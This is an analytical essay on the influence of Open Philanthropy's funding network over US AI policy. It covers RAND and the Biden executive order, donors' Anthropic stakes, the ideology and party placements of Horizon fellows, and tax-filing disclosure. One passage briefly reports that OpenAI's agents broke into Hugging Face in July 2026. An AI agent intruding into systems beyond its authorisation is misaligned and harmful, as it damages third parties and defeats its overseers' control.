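Cruz's larger accusation was that the Biden administration had pressed social media companies to censor Americans and was now using the supposed harms of AI to do it again with RAND's help. His evidence included two contracts for misinformation research that the Department of Homeland Security gave RAND in 2021 and 2022, and an April 2024 RAND paper suggesting that the government could set basic requirements for content moderation by AI platforms.

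These documents show that RAND studied misinformation and discussed ways to regulate it, but they do not show that it wrote rules on speech into the order. The part of section 4 closest to Cruz's complaint concerns ways to label and detect content that AI has generated, and it corresponds to none of Alstott's recommendations. Cruz was also mistaken about the donor. His letter calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI, when in fact its money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. (Matheny did have a link to Anthropic, as one of the trustees who help to oversee it, until he stepped down in December 2023.)

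In the Senate Commerce Committee letter, Cruz gave RAND until 27 September 2024 to respond. He asked for a detailed account of RAND's part in the order and the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on it or advised the government about it. He also asked which people at RAND had been paid for their work there by another organisation, a question that would cover Horizon's fellows. Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) reports five questions in all, including a request for a list of meetings.

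RAND appears to have made no public reply. Cruz's party was then in the minority, so he had little power to compel an answer. A full reply to his first two questions would settle much of the dispute about who did the drafting, and an answer to the one about grants would help establish who paid for it.

RAND's defence therefore rests on its earlier statements. In 2023 Hiday told Politico that Open Philanthropy's money did not affect RAND's recommendations and that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis. He also said that RAND exists to research important topics and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). On this view, officials writing an order on AI would naturally consult an institute that had studied the subject.

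According to a note in Alstott's testimony, RAND trains its staff about conflicts of interest, screens its projects for them and requires disclosure. It also puts its research through a "rigorous and exacting" quality check and discloses who paid for the research it publishes.

The last two safeguards apply to research publications, and none of the documents at issue here was one. The same note says that the testimony "is not a research publication" and that the opinions in it are Alstott's own. He had described his licensing proposal as "not a RAND report", and drafts that RAND staff write for the White House are not publications. Readers of a RAND study can look up its funder, but Alstott's written testimony to the senators does not mention that Open Philanthropy had given RAND millions of dollars for work on the same subject.

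As with CSET, the evidence does not show that Open Philanthropy dictated any conclusions, but a donor bound by rules against interference can still choose people who already agree with it.

### After the order's revocation

The RAND paper that Cruz quoted had warned that a new president could overturn the order, and advised Congress to consider more permanent legislation. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Section 4's reporting requirements depended on the order, so AI developers no longer had a federal duty to report on their largest models and computing clusters.

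About 16 months later, on 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The new order creates a category of "covered frontier models" and expands the government's oversight of them for national security. Companies take part voluntarily and do not need a licence or government approval before releasing a model.

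RAND has begun to do some of the testing that Alstott wanted the government to require. It runs a project called Canary with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own. The two organisations are working on ways to check advanced models for dangerous abilities, including biological ones, while the models are still in development. RAND's *Canary* lists the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme housed at TED, as the main funder, and says RAND's discretionary research funds support related work. Canary can warn developers that a model is dangerous, but they can still release it.

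## Do the funders stand to gain from the policies their grantees work on?

Open Philanthropy's main donors bought shares in Anthropic, one of the companies that AI rules would affect most, and the man who directed Open Philanthropy's AI strategy is married to one of Anthropic's founders. Critics cite such facts to make three different accusations, sometimes in the same sentence. The first is that AI companies pay the fellows in government offices, but there is no evidence that an AI company has paid Horizon's fellows. The second is that a donor who owns part of an AI company pays them, and there is good evidence that a donor with a stake in Anthropic paid for fellows. The third is that this donor profits from their work, for which there is little evidence.

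### The ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

The links to OpenAI are older, and none is known to have given Open Philanthropy a share in the company. In 2016 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. A year later Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesman, said the money was for safety work and was "not an equity investment". Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025).

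Moskovitz later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the company became more commercial. In 2021 he joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic, according to Politico. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic to put safety first, and Moskovitz became a non-voting observer on its board. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a *New York Times* article about the falling-out and his observer role, published on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

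| Who | Tie to an AI company | Dates | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $30 million grant to OpenAI | 2017 | None from the grant |
| Holden Karnofsky, former chief executive of Open Philanthropy | Seat on OpenAI's board | 2017 to 2021 | None known |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Early investment in Anthropic | 2021 to early 2025 | Shares that now belong to a nonprofit |
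| Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants | Seat on Anthropic's board | Held in October 2023, since given up | None, according to Open Philanthropy |
| Karnofsky | Marriage to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president; later a job there | Married by 2023; hired by February 2025 | His wife's shares |
| Jason Matheny, RAND's president | Seat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | September to December 2023 | None |

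Muehlhauser's two roles overlapped the most. In October 2023 he was one of Anthropic's four directors, and he also helped decide which researchers and institutions would get money to work on rules for companies like it. Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, but a director has a duty to the company whether or not he owns shares.

Karnofsky, who was Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy when Politico reported on the network in 2023, had far more money at stake through his household. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder holds about 240 million shares. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gives the offer price as $83, which makes Daniela Amodei's holding worth about $20 billion. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which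 would leave her with about $4 billion.

The shares cannot explain his interest in AI risk, since he published his case for working on it in 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed. But from 2021 he had a conflict of interest, whatever his motives, because he held a senior role at a major funder of AI policy work while his wife's wealth depended on an AI company. Levine may have been right when he told Politico it was "misguided" to think that money motivated Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees.

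### Matheny's three months as a trustee

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to keep commercial pressure from overriding the company's stated mission. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors through a special class of shares. These shares carry no right to profits, and the trustees are supposed to be "financially disinterested". Jeffrey Hiday, RAND's spokesman, used almost the same words about Matheny in 2023 and said RAND had reviewed his appointment as a trustee for conflicts of interest.

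Matheny became a trustee in September 2023 and stepped down that December. Ted Cruz's letter of September 2024 still listed him as a trustee nine months after he had left. He was, however, a trustee when President Biden signed the executive order that RAND's staff had helped to write, and its reporting rules applied to companies like Anthropic. Matheny had no financial stake in Anthropic, but he had responsibilities to it while RAND, his own institute, was helping the government to oversee it.

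Other people from the same circle have served as trustees. According to Anthropic, Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, was one of the original trustees and has finished his term. In October 2025 the trustees included Richard Fontaine, the head of the Center for a New American Security, which had received several Open Philanthropy grants.

### Who owns the Anthropic shares now?

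In early 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna transferred their stake, which the *New York Times* described as worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling it. Levine, speaking for the couple, would not tell the newspaper which nonprofit it was.

A more exact figure requires some guesswork. Longterm Wiki puts the stake's value at $500 million when the couple gave it away. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports a valuation of $1.5 trillion when the company went public, about 24 times as much. If the $500 million reflects the March 2025 valuation and the nonprofit has sold no shares, its stake would have been worth about $12 billion at the offer price had Anthropic issued no new shares. Anthropic has issued many, so the real figure is lower, but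 it could still rival the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has ever distributed.

A gift to a charity can reduce the donor's taxes, but a gift to a social welfare organisation, which has more freedom to lobby, usually can't. A nonprofit can also own shares in a company without having a say in it. Two charities that own Anthropic stock have given Dario Amodei, its chief executive, an irrevocable right to vote their shares, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

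The couple still owned the stake personally during the period that critics complain about most, when Horizon's first fellows took up their posts, senators drafted AI bills and RAND helped with the executive order. In 2023 the public's only assurance was Moskovitz's statement to a newspaper that any returns "will be entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". He appears to have kept that promise, but it was not binding, so someone judging the fellowships in 2023 could reasonably have counted him as an investor with a personal interest.

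### Do AI companies pay the fellows?

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight made the best-known version of the charge. He told Politico that fellows should not draft legislation or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers could conceivably gain. He also accused the AI industry of "inserting its staffers into Congress" to write its own rules.

Stretton's principle is sounder than his description. Horizon paid the fellows, and much of its early money came from Good Ventures, whose fortune came from Facebook. One fellow partly fits the description, having come straight from a job at OpenAI to work on AI for Senator Richard Blumenthal. A former employee may keep old loyalties, and perhaps shares, but that is different from OpenAI paying someone's salary in the Senate.

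AI companies have helped pay for congressional fellows through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, not through Horizon. If Stretton's complaint is about industry money, it applies much more directly to those fellows than to Horizon's. Anthropic also pays for fellows through a program called Claude Corps, but it places them in nonprofits rather than in government, according to Fortune (2026).

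Cruz made a similar mistake when he called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies". A company's charitable arm spends the company's money, and the company usually controls it. Here the money went to the companies, as a grant to OpenAI and an investment in Anthropic. The phrase would fit the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, to which Anthropic plans to give 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the offer price.

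More recent critics use looser language. The headline of Crozier (2026), *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, does not make clear who counts as an ally. The word could cover an investor, a founder's husband, a former trustee or someone who merely agrees with the company about risk, and these people have very different reasons to care about Anthropic's share price. "Ally" also describes Moskovitz less well than it once did. He told the *New York Times* that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

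### Would regulation help the biggest developers?

The donor would profit from the fellows' work only if the policies they worked on made Anthropic more valuable. The argument has mostly been about licensing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it would entrench the existing monopolies. Levine replied that the rules would burden companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic in particular, because they build the most dangerous systems, and would give smaller developers an advantage.

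Raji and Levine are partly talking about different licensing designs. Suppose a licence costs $20 million in tests, lawyers and paperwork. That would add 1% to the costs of a company that spends $2 billion on training a model, and 20% to those of a company that spends $100 million. If everyone needs a licence, Raji is clearly right. If the law exempts models below a certain amount of computing power, the smaller company pays nothing, and Levine is right as long as it stays below that threshold. But Raji's argument applies again if the company wants to build a model big enough to compete with the leaders. It then has to pay for a licence, wait for approval and accept that the government may refuse, while its rivals already have licences and staff who know the process.

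If a review takes three months, a developer loses three months of sales of its newest model, so a delay would hurt the developer with the most customers most. A regulator with the power to hold back unsafe models could also hold back Anthropic's. But Anthropic could gain a good deal from a licence that kept competitors from publishing their models for anyone to download, since free models compete with the ones it sells. Jeff Alstott's warning that nobody can recall a published model lends support to such a restriction. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had compared Open Philanthropy's network to Eric Schmidt's, also expected limits on who may work on "risky" AI to favour today's leading companies.

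Funders have less to gain or lose from reporting rules, because these rules cost a large developer little and do not let the government keep anyone out of the market.

The companies disagreed about licensing. Altman urged Congress to adopt it, and critics suspected that he wanted to protect OpenAI from competition. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Moskovitz had shares in Anthropic and no known shares in OpenAI, yet the researchers he funded supported licensing. This counts against the accusation that they were trying to enrich Anthropic, but it isn't conclusive, because companies sometimes misjudge or misstate their interests.

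Neither licensing nor the reporting requirements can have contributed much to Anthropic's 24-fold rise in value. Congress has not enacted licensing, and President Trump revoked the reporting requirements in January 2025, before the rise.

Export controls are a more plausible source of profit, although critics of the fellowships have said less about them. The October 2022 controls, which former CSET researchers working in the White House helped bring about, made it harder for Anthropic's Chinese competitors to get advanced chips. Moskovitz owned Anthropic shares by then and may well have benefited. But Saif Khan and his colleagues had started publishing the case for such controls in 2020, before Anthropic was founded. So even if Moskovitz gained from the controls, his grantees seem to have proposed them for unrelated reasons.

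### Can a charity have a conflict if nobody gets richer?

The couple can no longer profit personally from selling the shares they gave away, but whoever received them still has more money to spend when Anthropic does well. People who run foundations care about that even if they don't profit personally, because a bigger endowment means more grants, staff and influence. Federal law addresses a narrower version of this conflict by barring officials on loan from a nonprofit from taking part in decisions that affect the nonprofit's finances.

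The best reply is that a foundation worried about catastrophe wants money only to prevent one, so it would have no reason to protect its endowment by weakening a rule it thought would save lives. Moskovitz's public call for a slowdown supports this, since investors who expected Anthropic to follow his advice would probably pay less for its shares. A cynic could answer that if every company slowed down together, the leaders would keep their lead. Even so, few investors would welcome such advice, because a valuation of $1.5 trillion depends on a great deal of growth.

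The reply is strongest when it is obvious which policy is safer, and by Muehlhauser's account it often wasn't. A financial interest can most easily sway honest people when there are good arguments on both sides. A funder might be slower to support criticism of Anthropic than of OpenAI, or might find a proposal a little more convincing because Anthropic could easily comply with it. Grantees could do the same without being told to, because they hope for another grant.

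A 2026 investigation raised the question of whether a funder's financial ties could influence a grantee's work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse what had happened. Coefficient Giving had given Redwood $36 million the previous November, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. A damning report on OpenAI could help its competitor Anthropic, whose shares Coefficient's main donors had bought and then given to a nonprofit. Nothing suggests that this affected Redwood's work, and OpenAI itself chose Redwood, but the question would not have arisen if Redwood's funder had no link to a competitor.

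The conflict will probably grow as Anthropic's employees start giving their money away. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* names Coefficient as the biggest organisation that could receive significant sums. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to Pollard. When Smith mentioned the impression that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation", Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said it was "definitely not". He also said he had basically no idea how much the new donors would give.

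If current Anthropic employees give heavily to Coefficient's AI work, they will be paying for research on how the government should treat their employer, in which they probably still own shares. The claim that the industry funds the fellows would then be much closer to the truth than it was in 2023, although Anthropic itself would not be the donor.

Stan sees a related danger because independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on how highly investors value them. A rule that seriously reduced Anthropic's profits would also reduce the money available to the people who check whether Anthropic obeys it. A market fall unrelated to safety would have the same effect, even though the models would be just as dangerous as before.

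Charities ordinarily deal with this conflict of interest by selling donated shares quickly and investing the proceeds in something else. Coefficient could require this for gifts from Anthropic's staff, and the nonprofit that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's old stake could do it as soon as it is free to sell. The nonprofit would give up any later rise in the share price, which could cost it billions of dollars if Anthropic keeps growing. The donors would usually still own other Anthropic shares, so Coefficient would also need to keep them out of decisions about grants that concern the company.

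## Do the fellows share one ideology or serve one party?

When Open Philanthropy started the fellowship that became Horizon's, it openly preferred people who shared its priorities. Horizon now says it does not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. People who agree about AI can still vote differently. By the only published count, Horizon's fellows have worked in more Republican offices in Congress than Democratic ones.

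### What Open Philanthropy looked for

In the first call for applicants, in 2021, Open Philanthropy said it would largely look for three things besides seniority. The first on its list was "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities", and the others were a talent for policy work and some knowledge of technology. Applicants also had to explain, in up to 200 words, how their plans fitted the funder's goals.

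That August, someone asked in an online question session how the programme would differ from TechCongress and the AAAS fellowships. The organisers replied that fellows would have much the same experience. But when choosing fellows, Open Philanthropy was "particularly excited" by people who shared its focus on the long-term effects of a few technologies, especially AI and biosecurity. Remco Zwetsloot of Horizon and Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy later cited both programmes as precedents. The comparison fits how Horizon places fellows, but not how Open Philanthropy had said it would choose the first ones.

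Open Philanthropy (2022) softened its wording for the second cohort, dropping the word "longtermist" and asking for alignment with its priorities "in AI, biosecurity, and other global risks". In another document, last updated in August 2022, it said it would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risk and in how technology shapes the distant future. It also promised to value "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates "to share any particular worldview or affiliation", according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which quoted the document.

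These statements are compatible if "ideology" means a person's general politics, because a conservative and a socialist can both worry about engineered pandemics. The programme's web page, Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, invited a wider group to apply, namely people with an interest in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology "or" relevant expertise. An expert who thought the catastrophic risks were exaggerated could have applied, but would have started at a disadvantage under the criteria in the 2022 call.

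Spokespeople for Horizon and Open Philanthropy told Politico in 2023 that neither group screens candidates for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Levine added that Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows" even while the fellowship carried its name. But Open Philanthropy published the selection criteria, and Luke Muehlhauser was the programme officer in charge of the grant, so the funder influenced what reviewers looked for even if its staff did not read the applications.

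The denial was also in the present tense, but the fellows working in Congress in autumn 2023 would have applied under the 2021 or 2022 calls, both of which asked for alignment. Those calls asked for an interest in the problem rather than a belief that disaster is likely, which is a possible defense of the spokespeople, although in practice few people build a career around a risk they consider imaginary.

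### How a group can lean one way without a test of belief

The alignment criterion has since disappeared. In its 2025 notice, the Horizon Institute for Public Service doesn't ask applicants to agree with anyone's priorities, and in the 2026 notice, which Binghamton University reproduced, it asks mainly for knowledge of a technology. Horizon also grades application materials blind, so graders don't know whose they are, according to Opportunity Desk (2025), a site that lists openings. This protects applicants from prejudice about their names or backgrounds, but it can't hide their opinions, because the form still includes questions about their motivations.

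Even neutral graders can choose only among the people who apply. Horizon posted its 2025 notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. An effective altruist jobs board listed the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under the cause area "Global catastrophic risks". But Horizon also recruits through public universities, including Binghamton and Rutgers. Brian O'Neil, the biological threats graduate, applied because a professor recommended the fellowship, according to Georgetown University's *Alumni Profiles*.

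Horizon could select a large share of its fellows from effective altruism without asking applicants what they believe. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants hear of the fellowship through effective altruism and 700 hear of it elsewhere. If Horizon accepts 3% of each group, the first group makes up 30% of the fellows. But Horizon counts "deep self-study" as a form of expertise, and applicants in the first group may have spent years reading about AI risk. If Horizon accepts 6% of the first group and 3% of the second, the first group makes up 18 of the 39 fellows, or 46%.

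The choice of subjects also affects who applies. Most fellows come from AI or biotechnology, the two technologies that Open Philanthropy considers most dangerous. Only one was focused on space when The Chronicle of Philanthropy interviewed Zwetsloot in November 2023. Experts on broadband or children's privacy have less reason to apply. So do engineers who think AI is an ordinary technology, since they would have to give up a technology company's salary to work on a problem they don't consider urgent.

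The effect of the training is harder to judge. Zwetsloot says Horizon teaches no policy positions. In the 2021 question session, Open Philanthropy said it was hard to find people to run such programmes, partly because they needed to be familiar with its priorities. That suggests the early organisers knew those priorities, but not that they promoted them to fellows. Congressional fellows in the first two rounds were supposed to get three weeks of separate training, run with an outside institution that had already placed dozens of people. These fellows, who were the closest to legislation, therefore probably learned much of the job from people outside Open Philanthropy.

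Open Philanthropy also wanted more "translators" who could connect effective altruists with other people, and researchers with policymakers. It thought some fellows might later work for effective altruist organisations, and that lasting social ties would be valuable. This supports the critics' view that the programme began as part of a movement. It also suggests that the funder wanted people who could work with those who disagreed with them, which would be difficult for a group who all held the same beliefs.

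### What the fellows think

Nobody appears to have published a survey of Horizon fellows' views. The nearest substitute is a 2024 survey, cited by Forlini, in which 70% of the effective altruists surveyed were left-leaning. It is a poor substitute because no one has shown how many fellows are effective altruists, and effective altruists who go into government may differ from the rest of the movement.

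A Washington Examiner article critical of Horizon includes evidence that the fellows disagree with one another. A source close to Horizon who had socialised with fellows told the newspaper that the fellows held a wide range of views on effective altruism and export controls, and that some were sceptical of both. The newspaper also reported that some fellows had published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposing overly burdensome regulation.

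These essays show that not every fellow accepts the case for catastrophic risk, but they are weak evidence about the typical fellow. The Examiner did not name or count them. If five out of more than 80 fellows wrote such essays, the other 75 or more could still agree with Open Philanthropy about almost everything. Published writing is also a skewed sample of fellows' opinions, because fellows at think tanks write for the public, while those in senators' offices mostly write internal memos.

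A proper survey would ask Horizon fellows about their views on AI risk and their party affiliation before their training and again after their placement, and ask TechCongress fellows the same questions. If Horizon's fellows were far more worried about AI than TechCongress's from the start, that would suggest recruitment explains the difference. If they became more worried during the programme, the cause might be the training, the company of other fellows or what they learned about AI at work.

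Fearing AI has also become weaker evidence that someone belongs to a movement. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of House members urged their leaders to act on AI "before true catastrophes occur", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). People who voiced such fears in 2026 might have got them from the news, whereas in 2021 they had quite likely picked them up from effective altruists or people near them.

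### Nine Republican offices and six Democratic ones

The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones by late 2025. This is strong evidence against the idea that Horizon works only for Democrats, but the numbers are too small to show a preference for Republicans. If each placement were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would happen about 61% of the time.

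The think tanks have also become more politically varied. None of the ten think tank placements in the 2022 cohort was at a conservative institution. Since then, fellows have gone to the Heritage Foundation, one of the most influential conservative think tanks, and to the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation. Horizon may have sought a broader range of think tanks, or conservative institutions may have become more eager to hire AI specialists as Republicans gained power.

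A host's party is a poor guide to a fellow's views on AI, or even to the host's own. Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who is recruiting his own AI fellow, is arguably the most active House Republican on AI safety, as Irwin notes. Senator Josh Hawley, another Republican, joined a Democrat in proposing licences for advanced AI. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had a Horizon fellow when his office and Senator Elizabeth Warren's wrote joint letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. Someone who wanted tighter controls on AI could have worked comfortably in any of these Republican offices.

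So the nine-to-six count is much stronger evidence against partisanship than against ideological uniformity. One would expect a similar count from a movement that wanted influence in both parties. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) describes how an Anthropic-funded campaign network followed that strategy in the 2026 midterm elections, with one political committee for Democrats and another for Republicans. The network is separate from Horizon, but it shows that a group can back both parties while pursuing a single goal.

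The offices say that they, not Horizon, set the agenda. In 2023 a spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, said the senator decides his own policy and that senior staff always supervise his fellow. The Republican-led House Science Committee said its fellow worked to advance the committee's priorities, including innovation and American competitiveness. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy and was focused on biotechnology. Politicians are unlikely to admit that an outsider is steering them, but they can ignore a fellow or end the placement.

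Democrats won a House majority in November 2026, gaining more than 40 seats. The majority controls most committee jobs, so ambitious fellows have good reason to work for it. If more of the next fellows go to Democratic offices, that would not necessarily mean Horizon has changed its loyalties.

### How the accusation spread from left to right

In 2023 the best-known critics were researchers working on AI's present harms. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher, told Politico that the people in Open Philanthropy's network were "so homogenous in their ideology" and therefore much better coordinated than their opponents. She thought the network would draw lawmakers' attention away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy, and that rules such as licensing would protect the biggest companies. Civil rights and consumer groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Public Citizen,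 held their own briefing on Capitol Hill that September, but Raji considered them badly outmatched.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-authored the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, asked how likely the predicted catastrophes were and what evidence supported the predictions. He called the effective altruists' warnings "speculative science fiction" and worried that the movement was recruiting students whose opinions would then stay fixed for a long time. He also argued that Congress might make only one serious attempt at AI legislation before losing interest, so time spent on a distant risk would leave less for other problems.

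RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, answered that analysts can and should study catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. That is true of analysts, but Venkatasubramanian was talking about Congress, which has much less time. Levine said Open Philanthropy also funded many people who did not particularly share its worries about catastrophe. CSET's work on labour markets and present harms partly supports his claim, though it doesn't show how the fellows were chosen.

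Raji's case is strongest for the first two cohorts, when the funder asked for alignment. Her evidence gets weaker as Horizon recruits more widely, and no one has measured how uniform the later fellows are. But she was describing the whole network, not only the fellows, and a network can be well coordinated even if some of its members disagree, because they know one another and often depend on the same donor.

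In September 2026 the government attacked effective altruism. Several AI leaders had called for slower development, and President Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that fears of an AI takeover were a "hoax". The Department of War then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, as Scribner reported. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to bully the military. The posts were part of an organised effort, which Gold (2026) described in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* as casting effective altruists as the enemy.

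Conservative media added the charge of partisanship. Mizell, who reported the claims of a coordinated campaign, called Dustin Moskovitz a Democratic megadonor. A week later, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* an effort to target Anthropic by making its CEO, Dario Amodei, the face of AI "doomerism".

Conservatives have a more serious argument than the memes. If the United States slows down and China doesn't, China may take the lead in a technology with great military value. On this view, people who exaggerate the danger from AI do harm, and a rich donor to one party should not be able to put them in government offices when voters have chosen the other party. The argument has force even if every fellow is sincere and obeys every rule.

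The claim that the fellows share one ideology or serve one party fits these institutions rather badly. CSET's best-known proposal was to stop China from making its own advanced chips, and a fellow has worked on export controls for a Republican-led House committee. Horizon told the Washington Examiner in 2025 that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum" and that hosts determine the fellows' work. No pattern of placements could clear Horizon if critics count placements with Democrats as partisanship and placements with Republicans as infiltration, on the grounds that a Democratic donor would naturally want allies in Republican offices. A conservative who argued this would need other evidence, such as a fellow who worked against the host's wishes, and no such case is publicly known.

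Critics on the left still think effective altruism serves the technology companies. In October 2026, Gyauch-Lewis described it as a justification for Silicon Valley's oligarchs. The administration thinks the movement holds the companies back. Both could be partly right if regulation slowed the whole industry and also protected its leaders from new competitors. More often the two sides object to different things, but both assume that the people involved think alike.

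### Did anyone lose a post?

No fellow, programme or agency placement is known to have ended because of the attacks. Scribner's article on the attacks mentions Open Philanthropy but not Horizon, CSET or RAND, and reports no action against any fellow. Open Philanthropy no longer runs the original fellowship, according to a note on the fellowship's web page, but that is because Horizon had taken it over years earlier.

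In July 2026 Horizon was still recruiting for the executive branch, through its main fellowship and its faster programme for experienced professionals. It advertised that some alumni had taken jobs at the Department of War, which attacked effective altruism two months later. The officials who hire technical staff may not share the views of those who write the department's posts, or may not care about Horizon's history as long as the fellows are useful.

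The July notice came before the attacks, though, so it can't show how agencies reacted to them. An agency can end an assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act at any time without a public announcement, and can turn down a new fellow even more quietly. Fellows on the executive branch track will look for hosts in April and May 2027. If agencies have become wary of fellows, more of them will probably end up at think tanks or without a placement.

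## What did the public have a right to know, and what was disclosed?

In 2023, a senator whose AI fellow Horizon paid had to report it as the source of the salary, and the public could find that report fairly easily. Horizon had to report its large donors to the tax authorities, but the public could not see their names, and no rule required anyone to disclose publicly who funded Horizon.

### What a tax return shows

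American charities of Horizon's size file a Form 990 every year, which anyone may read and which lists income, spending, directors and the pay of senior staff. Zwetsloot and his co-founder Joan Gass each earned $175,000 in 2024, according to Grantable. Cause IQ, which also compiles filings, lists Michael Kratsios, later President Trump's science adviser, as a Horizon board member.

Charities list their large donors on an attachment called Schedule B, but a public charity can keep the names out of the public copy. The version of Horizon's 2022 tax return that Siviq reproduces has "RESTRICTED" in place of the donor's name and the amount.

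Readers can work out the amount from another part of the same return. To count as a public charity, an organisation must show that it doesn't rely too heavily on a few private donors. The form therefore counts each private donor's gifts only up to 2% of total support, which for Horizon was $238,760, and lists any excess separately. Horizon's excess was $11,599,230. Only one donor can have been over the limit, because two would together have given more than Horizon's total support. Adding back the $238,760 puts the single gift at $11,837,990.

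Private foundations must disclose more, because their tax return (Form 990-PF) lists every grant. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for July 2022 to June 2023 lists a grant of $11,837,990 to Horizon for general support. Compilers date the grant to 2023 because the foundation's financial year ended that year.

The foundation's return also raises doubts about the date of a gift to RAND. Open Philanthropy's website dates its $10.5 million award to October 2023, the month President Biden signed his executive order on AI, but Good Ventures listed a grant of that size in its accounts for the year ending in June. If these are the same gift, RAND had the money, or a promise of it, months before the order. That would weaken the argument that most of the 2023 money came too late to support RAND's work on the order.

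### How a donor's name drops out

A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity, called the sponsor. The donor takes a tax deduction when they put money in and later recommends where it should go, but the sponsor legally owns the money and makes the grants. If an engineer put $5 million of shares into such a fund in 2021 and recommended $1 million for Horizon in 2024, the public record would show $1 million from the sponsor to Horizon, with nothing connecting it to the engineer. Horizon might know who the engineer was, since sponsors usually pass on a donor's name unless the donor wants to stay anonymous.

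One very large sponsor, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, made 3,576 grants worth $3.2 billion in 2024, according to Grantable's *Silicon Valley Community Foundation*. The Washington Examiner describes it as a pass-through for many of the richest people in technology. Grantable lists a 2022 grant of $6,451,344 from the foundation to Horizon, with the stated purpose "Education".

These filings do not identify the donor. Moskovitz and Tuna are obvious candidates because Open Philanthropy recommends some of its grants through donor-advised funds, but so are many other people in Silicon Valley. Good Ventures Foundation stated on its return that it had put no money that year into a donor-advised fund that it or its insiders advised. The foundation is therefore an unlikely source, but its statement does not cover the couple's personal money or gifts from earlier years.

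The amount is also hard to reconcile with Horizon's donations. Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund provided all the money Horizon received in 2022, so the grant can't belong to that year. It is too big for 2023, when Horizon received $3,930,916 in donations. It is also more than all the donations from 2022 to 2024 that have no named source, which total about $4.8 million. Horizon may have received part of the grant after 2024, or the compilations may contain a mistake. The Examiner's statement that the foundation gave Horizon "millions" is probably right, but the exact figure and date are doubtful.

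### What Congress requires

Senators use Form 41.6, the Senate Ethics Committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025), to report who pays their fellows. They enter the name and address of the "sponsoring service or organization", which for a Horizon fellow is Horizon. The form has no space for the sponsor's own donors.

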